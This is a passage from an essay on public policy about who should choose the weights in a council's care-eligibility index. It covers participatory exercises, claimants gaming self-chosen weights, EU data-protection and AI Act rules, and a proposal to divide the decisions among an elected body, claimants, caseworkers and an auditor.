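In Pittsburgh and in the lung exercise, people weighted criteria that somebody else had selected, and nobody asked them about the supply being shared out. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) objects to this kind of participation. Its example is San Francisco, where from 2011 families ranked the public schools they wanted and an algorithm satisfied those rankings as far as it could. The school district hoped for fairer access and more mixed classrooms, but segregation got worse, and in 2018 the district voted to redesign the system.

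Families could rank all 72 elementary schools, but a parent without a car couldn't use a school that had no bus route. Touring schools took time that some parents didn't have. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which they couldn't request by ranking schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

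The council would have the same problem if it asked residents only to weight washing against company. Joan might say that she wouldn't need a paid visitor if the bus still stopped on her street. One participant in the kidney exercise similarly commented that more effort to find living donors would make many of the other questions unnecessary, but the weights could not reflect this.

This is a strong objection to treating such an exercise as the whole of democratic participation, but a weaker reason not to hold one, because the council has to share out this week's hours whether or not the bus comes back. Robertson and Salehi accept that preferences can be a useful signal, especially where people have roughly equal power. They also recommend public deliberation, with tools that show people what each option would do. In 2014, San Francisco's officials rejected a change because simulations showed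 it would make access less equal. The council could also show residents what each option would do, and begin by asking them what is missing from the list, including things other than care.

### Letting claimants choose their own weights

Self-chosen weights would avoid many of these disputes, but they fail when used to decide who gets support. Suppose Joan cares most about dressing herself, and her honest weights are 0.5 for washing and dressing, 0.3 for moving about and 0.2 for company. Her index is 40. Arthur cares most about company, so his weights are in the reverse order, and his index is 48. The council helps only people with an index of 36 or below, so it refuses both.

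Each could get a lower index without answering falsely about their needs. As with "benefit of the doubt" weighting, the most favourable choice is to put all the weight on the worst dimension. If Joan put it all on company and Arthur put it all on washing and dressing, both would have an index of 10. If the council required a weight of at least 0.2 on each dimension, both could still lower their index to 26. An assessor can check whether Joan can manage her buttons but not how much she minds, so honest applicants would lose places to those who worked out which weights to report.

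Joan has no incentive to exaggerate if the council first sets her budget using the same weights for everyone, and her own weights affect only how she spends it. If she has £6,000 a year and overstates how much she cares about company, she gets no extra money and ends up with visits when she would rather have help with dressing. England already works partly this way. Under the Care Act 2014, national criteria determine who is eligible, the council sets a personal budget, and the person can often take it as a payment and arrange her own care.

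Asking Joan how she wants to spend the money would be simpler still, and weights are a poor guide to spending. Company may matter most to her, but if a neighbour visits for free, she may want to spend all the money on help with dressing.

The incentive can also return if the council sets next year's budget by what she spent this year, because she then has a reason to spend it all. A provider may also try to influence her weights. Suppose the council pays it for improvements in her index, calculated with her own weights, and it can lower her need score for washing from 6 to 4 but can't lower her score for company. The index is 100 minus ten times the weighted average of the need scores, so if washing has a weight of 0.2, the two-point drop raises her index by 4 points (10 × 0.2 × 2). If the provider persuades her to raise that weight to 0.8, the same work raises her index by 16 points. Some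 people will need help with these choices, preferably from somebody who doesn't sell care or stand to inherit the savings.

### What EU law requires

If the council were in the European Union, the law would limit how it could use the index, whoever had set the weights. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as a refusal of care or money normally does. A government can pass a law allowing such decisions, but the law must contain suitable safeguards. If an agency relies on a contract or the person's explicit consent instead, she must be able to give her own view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

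The EU's Court of Justice has read these rules broadly. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score relies heavily on it. A council may therefore still be bound by the rules even if a clerk approves each decision. In 2025 the court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data to reach its result, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

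The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The system's developer must manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and disregard its output. A public authority must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system, and must tell people that it is using one. The people affected can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

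These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply to benefit decisions from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The data protection rules already apply, including to a simple weighted average like the council's, which may not count as AI under the Act because people wrote all its rules.

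Neither law specifies who should choose the weights. Joan could get an explanation and a human reviewer and still be assessed using weights for dressing and company that one official had chosen hastily.

### Dividing the choices

One way to deal with the faults of each candidate is to divide the decisions among them. Nobody has yet shown that the division proposed below would work better than leaving every decision to a department.

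| | Would decide | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| Elected body | Total budget, dimensions, dimension weights and person weights | Change an individual's result |
| Claimant | How to spend the budget she is given | Make it larger by choosing weights |
| Caseworker | Whether to override a result, with written reasons | Change the formula |
| Independent auditor | How to check the index, and when to suspend it | Set weights or run the service |

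The elected body would hold a public exercise before voting and report the answers of people who use the service separately from everyone else's. Experts and the developer would publish how each option would affect a set of real but anonymous cases. If the elected body departed from the public's weights, it would have to give reasons, as the lung committee did. The weights would expire after four years unless the elected body renewed them. The body would also have to choose between strict tiers and reserved shares, since the gaps between groups that Moon and Guha describe depend on that choice.

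To test the proposal, several councils could introduce it in half their districts, chosen at random, and keep their old procedures in the rest. A trial in a single town would have too few districts to detect anything but a very large effect. After two years the councils would compare the audit measure, the waiting times, the cost and the share of decisions that a blind second review would change. If people waited longer and the audit measure was no better, the councils should drop the proposal.

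The most obvious objection is cost. If the public exercise, the auditor and the extra paperwork cost £200,000 a year, and an hour of care costs £25, the council would give up 8,000 hours of care a year, enough to give about 25 people six hours a week. A small council couldn't justify that and would do better to share the exercise and the auditor with its neighbours.

Delay may do more harm, because claimants have to live with the old weights until the process ends, and the kidney project shows how long a careful process can take. The elected body could adopt provisional weights with an early expiry date, although provisional rules tend to become permanent. Dividing control also makes it easier to avoid blame, since the caseworker can point to the formula and the elected body can point to the public.

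The hardest objection is that a majority may outvote the people who most need the service. Suppose 10 residents in 100 have trouble speaking and would give communication a weight of 0.5, while the other 90 would give it 0.05. The average is 0.095. If the council counted the two groups equally, as the lung exercise did with its six, the weight would rise to 0.275, but each of the ten would have nine times the influence of any other resident. Someone would also have to decide which groups to recognise, and people with a rare condition might not be on the list. On Nussbaum's reasoning, floors that the elected body can't vote away would protect them better, though only against losses that the drafters foresaw.
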